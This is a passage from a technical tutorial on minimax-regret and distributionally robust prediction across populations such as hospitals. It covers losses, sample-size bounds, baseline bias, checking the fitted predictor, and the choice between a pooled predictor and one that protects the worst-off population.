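after $n$ observations. With equal starting weights, a hospital that resembles many others gets a better guarantee than an unusual one. Minimax regret ignores such numbers, so this approach partly answers the complaint that it is undemocratic.

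### The class must contain the mixtures

The capacity result requires the model class to contain each population's probabilities and their mixtures. If the only forecasts available in the example were 0.5 and 0.9, the minimax regret would be 0.368 instead of 0.102.

A mixture of logistic regression models need not be a logistic regression model. Logistic regression assumes that the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are a linear function of the covariates. Suppose that at one hospital the event has probability 0.5 for everyone, and at another the probability rises with age from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Both can be logistic curves, but their equal mixture rises from about 0.25 to about 0.75, and no logistic curve levels off at those values.

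Averaging the coefficients of two logistic regressions averages their log odds instead of their probabilities, so it doesn't produce the mixture either. In the example with one kind of patient, this gives a forecast of 0.75. The worst regret of that forecast is 0.144, higher than that of the simple midpoint.

An analyst who needs a logistic model can still find the minimax-regret one. Log loss is convex in the coefficients, so this model is an ordinary logistic regression on data reweighted by some set of population weights. The training loop described earlier finds those weights. The logistic model's worst regret may be higher than the capacity, and the difference is the extra regret from using the simpler model.

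### Losses built on a convex function

Squared loss and log loss belong to one family. Take any smooth, strictly convex function $\varphi$ and define

$$D(p, q) = \varphi(p) - \varphi(q) - \varphi'(q)(p - q).$$

This is the Bregman divergence, the height of the curve $\varphi$ at $p$ above its tangent at $q$. If $\varphi(p) = p^2$, the divergence is the squared distance $(p-q)^2$. If $\varphi(p) = -H(p)$, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for a yes-or-no response.

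In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues extend their results to this family. They start from generalised linear models, which include linear, logistic and Poisson regression. The loss is $\psi(f(x)) - y f(x)$, where $\psi$ is strictly convex and $f(x)$ is a score, such as the log odds. For logistic regression, $\psi(f) = \ln(1 + e^f)$. The regret is the average Bregman divergence between the population's mean response and the predicted mean. This divergence is generated by $\varphi$, the convex conjugate of $\psi$.

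Their Theorem C.1 gives the centre of the smallest ball around the populations when this divergence replaces squared distance. The predicted mean is $\sum_k \gamma_k f_k(x)$, a weighted average of the response functions, whichever loss in the family one uses. The loss affects only the weights, which maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma_k\, \varphi(f_k(X)) - \varphi\Big(\sum_k \gamma_k f_k(X)\Big)\Big].$$

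One then converts the averaged mean back into a score. For logistic regression, that means averaging the probabilities and then taking the log odds of the average.

Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, shows how the weights change. Suppose patients return to hospital on average once a year in one population and four times a year in another. If the true mean is $p$ and the prediction is $q$, the regret is the divergence $p \ln(p/q) - p + q$. The minimax-regret prediction is 2.34 visits, with a regret of 0.49 in both populations, while the midpoint of 2.5 has a worst regret of 0.58. The minimax-regret prediction is below the midpoint because the variance of a Poisson count grows with its mean, so an error of one visit matters more where visits are rare.

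For their theorem, Zhang and colleagues assume that the conjugate function is finite everywhere, but for logistic regression it is finite only for means between 0 and 1. The logistic version is still useful for forecasting yes-or-no outcomes, whose means always lie in that range. It is not useful for treatment effects that may be negative, because the logistic loss has no minimum when a treatment makes an event less likely. This limitation matters because treatment effects are the subject of their paper.

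For a yes-or-no response and one kind of patient, the minimax-regret forecast for any of these losses can be read from a plot of the lowest achievable risk against the event probability $p$. The curve is $H(p)$ for log loss and $p(1-p)$ for squared loss. A straight line joins the points on the curve at the lowest and highest event probabilities among the populations. The largest vertical gap between the curve and the line is the smallest achievable worst regret, and it occurs at the minimax-regret forecast. For squared loss the curve is a parabola, so the gap is always largest halfway between those two probabilities.

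### Worst-case cross-entropy without a baseline

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, study classification with several labelled populations and a new one whose covariates are known. They assume the new population's response probabilities could be any mixture of the old ones, and minimise the largest cross-entropy over these mixtures, measured on the new population's covariates. They don't subtract a baseline, so their method limits raw risk rather than regret.

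A forecast that gives each of $C$ possible responses probability $1/C$ has a cross-entropy risk of exactly $\ln C$ in every population. Minimising the largest cross-entropy is therefore the same as maximising the smallest gain over uniform guessing. Guo and colleagues' method thus has the strengths and weaknesses of maximin gain. In particular, it removes effects that change sign, which suits their aim of finding stable patterns.

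Their main contribution is statistical. They derive fast convergence rates for the fitted coefficients, which is difficult because the maximum over populations makes the objective non-smooth. They also show that the estimates may not be approximately normal even in large samples, so the usual confidence intervals can fail. This happens when the populations are so similar that the data barely determine the weights, or when one population gets nearly all the weight. They use random perturbations to build intervals that remain valid in both cases.

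In a simulation with two source populations, the first one's share of the data ranged from 10% to 90%. The proposed method always had a lower worst-case risk than group DRO or pooling, and only pooling was sensitive to the shares. The comparison favours the proposed method because it directly minimises the measure used, worst-case risk over the new population's covariates.

Subtracting an estimated baseline risk for each population would turn the method into minimax regret. The optimisation would be no harder, but the rates and intervals would also have to account for errors in those baselines. Similar populations would still have unstable weights, and some populations often have zero weight under minimax regret, so the usual intervals could fail in that case too.

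### Yes-or-no labels

Sometimes a hospital needs a decision, such as whether to reserve a bed for a second week, rather than a probability. The usual measure is 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. In a population where the event has probability $p$, the better label is wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$, and choosing the other label raises the error rate by $|2p - 1|$.

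Populations with different event probabilities can share an optimal prediction under this loss. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, predicting 1 has zero regret in both populations. Populations conflict only when their probabilities are on opposite sides of one half, such as 0.9 and 0.2.

| Rule | Regret where the probability is 0.9 | Regret where it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
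| Always predict 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Predict 1 with probability 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Predict 1 with probability 0.571 | 0.343 | 0.343 |

The best fixed label has a worst regret of 0.6. Randomly predicting 1 with probability $r$ gives regrets of $0.8(1-r)$ and $0.6r$ in the two populations. These are equal at $r = 4/7$, or about 0.571, which lowers the worst regret to 0.343. The fair coin in the third row is the minimax-risk rule, with an error rate of 0.5 in both populations.

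The picture of a curve and a line also applies here, with $\min(p, 1-p)$ as the curve. It has a sharp peak at one half, where its gap above the line is largest. The least favourable mixture therefore has an event probability of exactly one half, which makes both labels equally good for that mixture. A routine that fits the weighted data can return either label, with a worst regret of 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the label. As with the alternating rounds in the previous section, only averaging the two labels gives the right answer.

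Random labels are hard to defend to patients, but a fixed rule can sometimes do as well. Suppose there are seven equally common kinds of patient, all with an event probability of 0.9 in one population and 0.2 in the other. Predicting 1 for four kinds and 0 for the other three gives a regret of 0.343 in both populations. The rule is still arbitrary, because patients with identical risks get different labels.

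### What surrogate losses guarantee

Even with a single population, 0–1 loss is hard to minimise. A classifier usually computes a score and predicts 1 if the score is positive. A small change in the coefficients usually changes no predictions, so the error rate is flat between jumps and its gradient gives no direction for improvement. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general. Analysts therefore minimise a smoother surrogate loss, such as log loss, and convert the fitted model's output into labels.

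Mo and colleagues say their fast algorithm is also suitable for the exponential loss, another common surrogate. Its curvature is unbounded, so their convergence guarantee holds only if the coefficients are bounded. Log loss has bounded curvature, but this curvature shrinks toward zero as forecasts approach 0 or 1. A small penalty on the coefficients helps in that case.

A low log-loss regret does limit the regret under 0–1 loss. Suppose one predicts 1 whenever the forecast $q$ is above one half. If this is the worse label, then $q$ and the true probability $p$ are on opposite sides of one half, so $p$ is at least as far from $q$ as from one half. The added error, $|2p-1|$, is then at most $2|p - q|$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that $2(p-q)^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. Averaging over patients gives

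$$\text{0–1 regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{2 \times \text{log-loss regret}}.$$

With one population and a rich enough model, the log-loss regret can approach zero, and the 0–1 regret then approaches zero too. When populations conflict, the worst-case log-loss regret can't approach zero, and the bound it gives on the 0–1 regret may be too loose to help. Suppose label 1 has probability 0.9 in one population and 0.2 in another. The minimax-regret forecast under log loss is then 0.562, with a regret of 0.276 in both populations. This bounds the 0–1 regret by 0.74, but always predicting 1 has a worst-case regret of only 0.6.

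Minimising the worst log-loss regret also does not always minimise the worst 0–1 regret. With the seven kinds of patient, the log-loss forecast is 0.562 for every kind, so everyone gets the label 1 and the worst 0–1 regret is 0.6. The fixed rule has a worst 0–1 regret of 0.343, but minimising the worst log-loss regret would not produce that rule even with more data or a richer model.

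## Sample sizes, noisy baselines and checking the fitted predictor

With real data, a hospital's risk and baseline risk are both estimates. The estimated risk is usually the average loss over the hospital's records, and the estimated baseline risk is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the class reaches on those records. Both estimates are poor when a hospital has few records. Since only the largest regrets determine the fitted predictor, one bad estimate can change it.

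### How the error falls with sample size

Agarwal and Zhang treat the data as one sample and each population as a reweighting of it. A hospital with a tenth of the records corresponds to a weight of ten on its own records and zero on the others. In terms of separate populations, their Theorem 2 says that for bounded losses that change smoothly enough with the prediction, the fitted predictor $\hat f$ satisfies, with high probability,

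$$\max_k \text{Regret}_k(\hat f) \;\le\; R^* + c\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_{\min}}} + \frac{d}{n_{\min}}\right).$$

Here $R^*$ is the smallest achievable worst regret, $n_{\min}$ is the number of records in the smallest population, and $c$ is a constant. The complexity of the problem is measured by $d$, which for linear predictors is roughly the number of coefficients plus the logarithm of the number of populations.

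Mo and colleagues reach the same conclusion for separate samples in their Theorem 6. The number of populations has little effect on the bound. With twelve coefficients, going from 100 hospitals to 10,000 raises its main term by about 13%, while halving the smallest sample raises it by 41%. In their kidney data, 100 transplant centres supply 41,799 patients, but the bound depends mainly on the smallest centre, which has only 210.

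This worst-case bound can be too pessimistic. At (3, 0), C's true regret is 2 and the largest regret is 4, so errors in C's regret don't change the maximum there unless they exceed 2.

For squared loss and a convex class, Agarwal and Zhang's Theorem 4 improves the error term to

$$c\left(\sqrt{R^*\,\frac{d}{n_{\min}}} + \frac{d}{n_{\min}}\right).$$

They summarise this as a rate of $1/n$, but that describes the regret only up to a constant multiple of $R^*$. If the populations conflict, $R^*$ is positive and the square-root term dominates in large samples, so the error shrinks more slowly than $1/n$. If they share a best predictor, $R^* = 0$ and the square-root term disappears. With $d/n_{\min} = 0.01$ and the constant ignored, the error term is 0.06 for $R^* = 0.25$ and 0.01 for $R^* = 0$. Four times as much data reduces the first to about 0.03 and the second to 0.0025.

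The improvement comes from comparing two predictors on the same patients. Suppose a predictor has a regret of 0.01 in C and the noise is normally distributed. Its average loss over $n$ patients has a standard deviation of about $22.6/\sqrt n$, nearly all of it from noise. The best predictor for C makes nearly the same errors, so the difference between the two average losses has a standard deviation of only $0.8/\sqrt n$.

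Minimax risk includes no such comparison, so the noise doesn't cancel. Agarwal and Zhang's Proposition 6 gives an example with two populations, squared loss and a convex class where the worst-case risk of the fitted minimax-risk predictor exceeds the lowest possible value by order $1/\sqrt n$, with probability at least 2/45. Minimax regret has a faster rate if $R^*$ is close to zero, but otherwise the two methods have the same rate.

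### Groups that the covariates reveal

The smallest population need not limit the others if the covariates show which group a patient belongs to, as they do for age groups. Multi-group learning covers this case. It requires one predictor to do nearly as well in every group as the best member of the class for that group, and the groups may overlap. Since the predictor can treat the groups differently, it can often bring every group's regret close to zero, which is impossible when the best predictions for patients with the same covariates differ between hospitals.

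In *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) study groups that each have a perfect classifier in the class. A group's error then falls as $1/N_g$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{N_g}$, where $N_g$ is the expected number of records from that group. However, finding a suitable classifier with their method is NP-hard in general.

Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, obtain the faster rate without assuming perfect classifiers. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is enough that the class contains the best possible classifier for the group and that the probability of a yes stays at least a fixed distance from one half. The same procedure gives the fast rate in groups that meet the condition and the slow rate in the rest, without the analyst having to know which groups meet it. They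 also prove that the penalty for having many groups, a factor of the square root of the logarithm of their number, is unavoidable in general.

### Rescaling regret by sample size

Agarwal and Zhang propose a scaled version of minimax regret, SMRO, to give each population an error bound that depends on its own sample. It minimises

$$\max_k \; \frac{\hat R_k(f) - \min_{g \in \mathcal F} \hat R_k(g)}{c_k},$$

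where $\hat R_k$ is the average loss in the sample and $c_k$ is larger for populations with less data. If one predictor is best for every population, the regret in population $k$ is then at most of order $d/n_k$ for squared loss and a convex class. A large hospital no longer has a weak guarantee because a small one took part.

The rescaling hurts performance when the populations conflict. For squared loss, $c_k$ is one over population $k$'s share of the data, and in the general version it is close to one over the square root of that share. The table shows both versions for A, B and C with unlimited data.

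| | Minimax regret | SMRO, general version | SMRO, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | (3, 0) | (2.49, 0) | (2.04, 0) |
| Regret in A | 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Regret in B | 4 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Regret in C | 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Agarwal and Zhang write that SMRO keeps the worst-case guarantees of the original method, but here it more than doubles the worst regret. It also makes the predictor depend on the training shares again, and collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help. SMRO is therefore best for populations an analyst expects to agree closely.

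Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, also weight the populations by sample size. Their weights raise the same concern. They obtain a separate rate for each population when the losses are convex.

### A baseline fitted to the same data

The usual estimate of the baseline risk is too low. A hospital's own least-squares fit follows part of the noise in its records. With $p$ coefficients and $n_k$ records, the fit's mean squared error on those records is on average

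$$\sigma_k^2\left(1 - \frac{p}{n_k}\right),$$

although the true baseline is $\sigma_k^2$. The average loss of a fixed predictor $b$ has no such bias. Subtracting the baseline estimate from it gives an estimated regret whose average is

$$\text{Regret}_k(b) + \frac{p}{n_k}\,\sigma_k^2.$$

This calculation assumes that the linear model is correct in the hospital and that the noise level is the same for all its patients.

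If the three hospitals have 100 patients in total, in the usual proportions, the estimated regrets at (3, 0) are on average as follows.

| | Patients | True regret | Bias | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 0.025 | 4.03 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

C now looks like the worst population only because it has few patients and they are hard to predict. The criterion was chosen to exclude noise, but it now includes a fraction $p/n_k$ of the noise level. If a hospital has no more patients than the model has coefficients, its own model will usually fit its records perfectly. The estimated baseline is then zero, so the method minimises that hospital's raw error.

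This is the same distortion that favours inaccurate models when one combines separate fits. With ten patients and normal noise, C's estimated coefficients lie outside the circle around A and B in about half of samples, and C then gets a positive weight.

The damage to the predictor is small in this example. If C's second coefficient is estimated one standard error too high, at 2.26, the predictor moves from (3, 0) to (3, 0.47), and the true regret in A and B rises from 4 to 4.2. But the bias grows with the number of coefficients, and hospitals with small samples and high noise can largely determine the fit. If $\sigma_k^2 p/n_k$ is the same everywhere, the bias raises all the regrets equally and does much less harm.

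Mo and colleagues subtract the biased baseline without correcting it. Their bound allows for this because the bias is of order $p/n$, which is smaller than the main error term in large samples. Most of their simulations use five coefficients and 1,000 records per population, so only 0.5% of the noise remains after the subtraction. The bias is larger in the kidney data. They set aside 100 patients per centre for testing, which leaves 110 for training in the smallest centre. With at least twelve covariates, 11% or more of the noise remains there, compared with about 1% in the largest centre.

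### Correcting the baseline

For linear regression, dividing the sum of squared residuals by $n_k - p$ instead of $n_k$ makes the baseline estimate unbiased under the same assumptions. In C, this raises the estimate's average from 12.8 to 16.

The correction removes the bias but not the random error. With ten patients, C's corrected regret at (3, 0) averages 2, but its standard deviation is about 5, so no correction can reliably show whether C is the worst population. In larger problems, the bias can exceed the random error. With twelve coefficients and 100 patients in C, the bias would be 1.9 and the standard deviation of the uncorrected estimate about 1.4.

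Flexible models such as random forests have no simple count of coefficients to subtract, but one can instead fit the hospital's model on some records and measure its loss on others. This reverses the bias, making the estimated baseline too high and the regret too low, because a model fitted to a finite sample has a higher risk than the best one in the class. With ten training patients and normally distributed covariates, C's own linear model has an average risk of 20.6, compared with a baseline of 16. If the ten patients were split in half, a model fitted to five would have an average risk of 32. Using separate data therefore works well for large samples but badly for very small ones.

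Another option is to move the estimates for small populations towards the common mean. Suppose a coefficient has a variance of 1 across a hundred hospitals, and each hospital's estimate has an error variance of 1. The estimates then have a variance of 2, which makes the hospitals look more different than they are. Moving each estimate halfway to the mean gives the lowest average squared error, but it reduces the variance of the estimates to ½, so the hospitals look too similar. If the covariates have variance 1, adding the remaining error variance of ½ per coefficient to each squared distance makes the estimated regrets correct on average.

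The amount of shrinkage should depend on the noise level and the sample size. If the true variance between hospitals is 1, hospital B's estimates should keep 91% of their distance from the mean and hospital C's only 38%, although both have ten patients. Shrinkage works if the hospitals resemble draws from a common source. But a small hospital that is unusual will look more ordinary than it is, so the predictor will protect it less.

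### Data needed for minimax risk and minimax regret

For convex losses, estimating the baselines adds surprisingly little to the amount of data that minimax regret needs. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe a method with three stages, each using a fresh sample of the same size from every population:

1. fit a separate model to each population;
2. measure the loss of each model to estimate the baselines;
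3. find the shared predictor with the smallest worst regret, using those baselines.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable worst regret, the method needs a total number of records of order

$$\frac{K \log K}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This sample size is of the same order as the best known methods need for minimax risk, and no method for minimax risk can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor. Estimating the baselines therefore increases the sample size by a constant factor, about three in this version. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also give a version that improves the baselines and the shared predictor together, so the analyst can stop at any time. The baselines are too high at first, but this bias shrinks fast enough to preserve the rate up to logarithmic factors. The proofs require bounded losses, coefficients and gradients, and the size of these bounds affects the constants.

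For classification, the comparison depends on how rich the class is. Research on multi-distribution learning asks how many records a learner needs in total if it can choose which population to sample next. The answer depends on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of cases that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, report that work completed in 2024 settled the question for minimax risk, up to logarithms, at

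$$\frac{d + K}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $d = 20$, $K = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 48,000 records before constants, while learning each population separately would take 800,000. A method that takes equal samples from every population can't reduce the total as much. Cao and colleagues' method for learning a single neuron needs a total of order $Kd/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms. Hospitals usually can't choose where the next patient comes from, so they often can't achieve the lower figure.

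Hanashiro and colleagues then consider populations that share one best classifier, with label noise that stays below one half for every kind of patient. In a single population, this noise condition reduces the requirement from order $d/\varepsilon^2$ to $d/\varepsilon$. One might therefore hope for $(d+K)/\varepsilon$ with several populations. They prove that, at a constant noise level, any method needs at least order

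$$\frac d\varepsilon + K \min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\, \frac d\varepsilon\right\}.$$

With the same numbers, the hoped-for figure is 2,400 and the lower limit is 40,400, again before constants. Learning the populations separately would take 40,000, so sharing data does not help. This is because a learner must determine whether a classifier is good enough in each population, which takes many records even if all the populations have the same best classifier.

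The limit applies to minimax risk as well as to regret. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that achieving low regret, which here means matching each population's own unknown best error, also requires at least order $K\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ samples. This extra term exceeds the others only if $d$ is larger than about $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 400 in the example. Low regret is therefore harder to achieve than low raw error for very rich classes, but may be no harder for simple ones.

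Their learner is allowed to use a different classifier in each population. A single classifier that works in every population would also solve their problem, so the lower limits on the number of records apply to it too. It is still an open question how many records are enough to learn a single classifier.

Regret can also be the easier target when the populations are unknown. In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) study least squares when a future population differs from the observed one by a limited amount, measured by how far records must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When this distance is very small, minimising the worst risk also gives the best possible rate for regret. At larger distances, minimising the worst risk can give a regret that exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows with the number of covariates, while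 minimising the worst regret still attains the best rate.

### Checking the fitted predictor

The training data give a poor estimate of the final predictor's regret, since both the predictor and the baselines fit some of the noise in those data. The check should start with fresh patients from every hospital. For each patient, the analyst subtracts the squared error of the hospital's own model from that of the shared predictor, then averages these differences and reports the average with an interval.

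Using the same patients for both models makes the interval much narrower. With normal noise and covariates, an interval of ±1 for C's regret at (3, 0) takes about 520 patients if C's own model is accurate. Using different patients would take about 4,500 for each model. For classification, Hanashiro and colleagues prove a similar result in Lemma 4.2. With an accurate reference classifier and bounded label noise, the number of fresh cases needed to check a candidate grows as $1/\varepsilon$. The number needed to check its error rate alone grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, even when the best error rate is known.

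A clearly negative average means the shared predictor beats the hospital's own model. C should expect this with ten training patients, because its own model has an average risk of 20.6, compared with 18 for the shared predictor. The true regret is still 2, but C would do worse by switching to its own model. If the average is positive and far above the regret on the training data, the shared predictor has probably overfitted.

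The largest estimated regret needs separate treatment, because taking a maximum favours populations whose regret was overestimated. Suppose 100 hospitals all have a true regret of 2, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5. The largest estimate will be about 3.25 on average. One remedy is to widen the intervals from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors on each side, which gives a probability of about 95% that all 100 cover the truth. Another is to use half of the fresh data to find the worst hospital and the other half to measure its regret. If the second estimate is much lower than the first, the first was high partly by chance. The second estimate can understate the true maximum, since the hospital chosen using the first half may not be the worst one.

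The next step is to check which hospitals receive weight. If a small, noisy hospital loses its weight after the baseline correction, that weight was due to noise. A large weight that survives the correction may reflect a real difference, as in B, or a coding error, so someone should inspect the hospital's records. Refitting on random resamples of the patients also helps. If the weights change a lot between resamples but the predictions don't, the instability is harmless, because several sets of weights can give the same predictor. If the predictions also change a lot, there are too few data to identify the worst populations.

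Refitting without each hospital in turn shows how much the predictor depends on it. With accurate estimates, the example gives the following results.

| Hospital left out | Refitted predictor | Worst regret in the other two | Regret in the hospital left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| B | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| C | (3, 0) | 4 | 2 |

The same refits test the predictor on populations not used to fit it. A hospital that is left out can have a higher regret than all the hospitals still in the fit, as A and B do here, but in a linear model this can happen to at most $p + 1$ hospitals. If it happens to many more on fresh data, the regrets in the test data differ from those used for fitting, most likely because the samples are small.

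In the kidney study, Mo and colleagues held back 100 random patients from each of the 100 centres and repeated the split 30 times. This measures how well the predictor works for future patients at those centres. To learn how well it would work at a new centre, one has to leave out all patients from some centres, both when fitting the predictor and when choosing the covariates or the amount of shrinkage.

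## Choosing between the pooled average and the worst case

For hospitals A, B and C, the pooled predictor (1.5, 0.1) has the lower average regret, 1.54 against 3.8, and the minimax-regret predictor (3, 0) has the lower worst-case regret, 4 against 12.26. The choice depends mainly on where future patients will come from and on how much it matters if the predictor serves one hospital very badly.

### How far the shares have to move

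Suppose B's share of future patients is $q$, while A and C keep their training ratio of 8 to 1. The average regrets are then

$$\text{pooled: } 0.35(1-q) + 12.26q, \qquad \text{minimax regret: } 3.78(1-q) + 4q.$$

The two averages are equal when B's share is about 29%. B supplied 10% of the training data, so its share would have to almost triple before (3, 0) had the lower average.

The break-even point follows from the earlier identity that, for any mix of patients, a predictor's average regret is its squared distance from the best predictor for that mix, plus a constant. Of two predictors, the one closer to that best predictor therefore has the lower average regret. A shift towards C doesn't help (3, 0). Even if every future patient came from C, the pooled predictor would have a regret of 1.06 and (3, 0) a regret of 2. The minimax-regret predictor has the lower average regret only if patients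 shift towards a hospital where the pooled predictor has high regret.

An analyst who knows the new shares should refit with them instead of using either predictor. With 29% of patients from B, refitting gives (2.25, 0.08), which has an average regret of 3.28, compared with 3.84 for each of the other two.

Average regret is linear in the shares, so when the future shares are uncertain, expected regret depends only on their expected values. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all future patients will come from B and an 80% chance that nothing will change. B's expected share is then 28%, and the pooled predictor still has slightly lower expected regret than (3, 0). Uncertainty about the shares therefore doesn't justify using the worst case unless nobody can put a sensible probability on such a shift, or something other than average regret matters.

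### Reasons to protect the worst-off population

Training shares often depend on accidents of data collection. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) describes a medical case in which each population consists of patients who had the same combination of tests. Each population's share of the data depends on how often doctors ordered that combination, which may change with clinical practice. If nobody can say how the shares will change, the training shares are a poor basis for choosing a predictor.

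*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) supports this concern with theory. It compares ordinary training on one source population with methods that guard against shifts away from it. Ordinary training offers no protection against a shifted target, and the shift-related terms in the error bounds are more favourable for the robust methods. But a better bound doesn't guarantee a lower error on any particular target.

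The worst case can also matter when the shares are certain. If three hospitals must adopt one predictor and each has an equal claim to a good one, hospital B can object to a regret of 12.26 even though it has only a tenth of the patients. Savage considered this setting in his argument about groups that have to act together.

Large errors may also do disproportionate harm. Suppose the harm in a hospital grows with the square of its regret. With the training shares, the average harm is 15.2 for the pooled predictor and 14.8 for the minimax-regret predictor, (3, 0), so minimax regret does slightly less harm even without any shift. A predictor between them, (2.3, 0), does much better than either, with an average harm of 7.7. Higher powers of regret put more weight on the hospital with the largest regret, and in the limit only that regret counts.

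### Reasons to pool

Pooling is the right choice for an insurer that knows its mix of patients, expects it to stay the same and cares about total cost. Protecting B would more than double the insurer's average regret to guard against a change it doesn't expect.

Corrupted data are a stronger reason to prefer the pooled predictor. If B's coefficients of (5, 0) came from a coding error and the hospital actually resembled A, then (3, 0) would have a regret of 4 in hospitals that supply 90% of the patients, compared with 0.26 for the pooled predictor. Minimax regret gives the most influence to the populations that look most unusual, whose data are also the most likely to contain mistakes.

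Pooling is better when the populations hardly differ, because it uses all the data. How small the differences must be depends on the noise. In an example with two hospitals and one covariate of variance 1, the first hospital has 80 patients, the second has 10, and both have a noise level of 1. The pooled coefficient is close to the first hospital's. The midpoint of the two hospitals' own estimates has less bias for the second hospital but relies much more on its ten patients. The midpoint has lower expected regret in the worse-served hospital once the true coefficients differ by more than about 0.18. If the second hospital instead has C's noise level of 16, they must differ by more than about 0.83.

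In both cases, the break-even difference is smaller than the standard error of the difference estimated from these samples. An analyst who cares about the worst-served hospital therefore shouldn't pool merely because a test finds no significant difference. With many hospitals, the case for pooling becomes stronger again, because the most extreme estimates are extreme partly by chance.

### Predictors in between

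The analyst doesn't have to choose one extreme.

| Predictor | Average regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.1), pooled | 1.54 | 12.26 |
| (2, 0) | 1.8 | 9 |
| (2.5, 0) | 2.55 | 6.25 |
| (3, 0), minimax regret | 3.8 | 4 |

The first step away from pooling, to (2, 0), lowers the worst regret by 3.26 and raises the average by only 0.26, because the average changes slowly near its minimum. The last step, from (2.5, 0) to (3, 0), lowers the worst regret by 2.25 and raises the average by 1.25.

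To find such predictors in general, one can minimise

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{average regret} + \lambda \times \text{worst regret}$$

for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. As $\lambda$ grows from 0 in the example, the solution moves in a straight line from the pooled predictor towards B's coefficients. It is (2, 0.09) at $\lambda = 1/7$ and reaches (3, 0.06) at $\lambda = 3/7$, where A's regret catches up with B's. After that it barely moves. Giving the worst regret 43% of the weight is therefore almost the same as giving it all the weight.

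Alternatively, one can set a limit on the worst regret and minimise the average regret subject to it. Varying the limit between 4 and 12.26 gives the same predictors as varying $\lambda$, and a limit is easier to explain to the hospitals. For example, they could agree that no hospital's mean squared error should exceed that of its own best model by more than 9. The lowest possible average regret is then 1.79, so (2, 0) is very nearly the best choice.

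### When the patient's population is known

This assumes that one predictor must serve everyone. If each patient's hospital is known and every hospital has plenty of data, separate models reduce the regret to almost zero everywhere, so no trade-off is needed. A small hospital may still do better with the shared predictor, as hospital C did when it had only ten training patients.

A hospital with no detailed records may still be able to adapt a shared model. Suppose $X_1$ is either 1 or −1, and B publishes only the average response for each value, 5 and −5 respectively. The shared predictor (3, 0) gives 3 and −3, so these two averages are enough to show that the first coefficient should be 5.

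Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, develop a general method of this kind. They start with a model fitted to detailed records from one population. For the population where the model will be used, they have only subgroup counts and averages. They use these summaries to estimate which way to move the coefficients to reduce the error there, then take one step in that direction. Because a long step based on noisy averages can make predictions worse, they choose the step length from the sample sizes and the estimated size of the shift.

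Zhang and Rothenhäusler's theory assumes that the populations differ as if someone had randomly raised and lowered the probability of different kinds of records, so both the covariates and the response function can change. Under this assumption, any step shorter than twice the best length reduces the expected regret in large samples. They point out that worst-case methods don't use this pattern of random differences.

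They tested the method on five years of daily sales of 50 items in ten shops, adapting a model from one shop to the others. The adapted model predicted better than the original and nearly as well as a version that used the test data to choose the step length. On their other data sets, adaptation generally improved on the original model, even where the assumption held only partly. They compared the method only with the original model and with other ways of using the summaries, so the results don't show how much adaptation gains over a minimax-regret predictor. But if the new hospital can supply a few reliable averages, using them makes more sense than preparing for every possible hospital.

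### Simulations and kidney transplants

In the simulations described earlier, Mo and colleagues also varied how common unusual populations were. Each population had five coefficients, drawn from either a large ball of radius 3 or a small ball of radius 1 inside it. The small ball touches the edge of the large one, so its populations all lie to one side. As fewer populations came from the large ball, the pooled predictor's worst regret rose substantially, while the minimax-regret predictor's worst regret stayed stable. When all populations came from the large ball, the two methods did almost equally well.

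With unlimited data, the calculated worst regret in this design is 21.2 for pooling and 9 for minimax regret if a fifth of the populations come from the large ball. The average regret is 2.5 for pooling and 5.1 for minimax regret. Minimax regret therefore cuts the worst regret by more than half but doubles the average. The test populations come from the same source as the training populations, so a new hospital that uses minimax regret should also expect a regret of 5.1 if there is no reason to think it is unusual.

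The kidney data are a harder test because nobody designed the differences between the centres. Mo and colleagues took the 100 US transplant centres with the most usable data and predicted the time from transplant until the kidney failed or the patient died, using facts about the patient and donor such as age, diabetes and how long the kidney had been in cold storage. Every patient in the data had eventually had one of these outcomes, so the study is a comparison of methods rather than a tool for the clinic, where doctors don't know in advance whose transplant will fail.

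On the original data, pooling, minimax regret, minimax risk and maximin gain had similar worst-case regrets on held-out patients. Pooling did slightly better than the rest, even though minimax regret is designed to minimise this measure. The centres differ in their fitted coefficients and noise levels, but apparently not by enough to justify relying on the most extreme ones. The test is also noisy, because it takes the largest of 100 regrets, each computed from 100 patients.

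Mo and colleagues then made the centre with the largest total residuals more unusual. They added up to 0.4 to each of its coefficients, added random noise with a variance of up to 1 to its responses, or did both.

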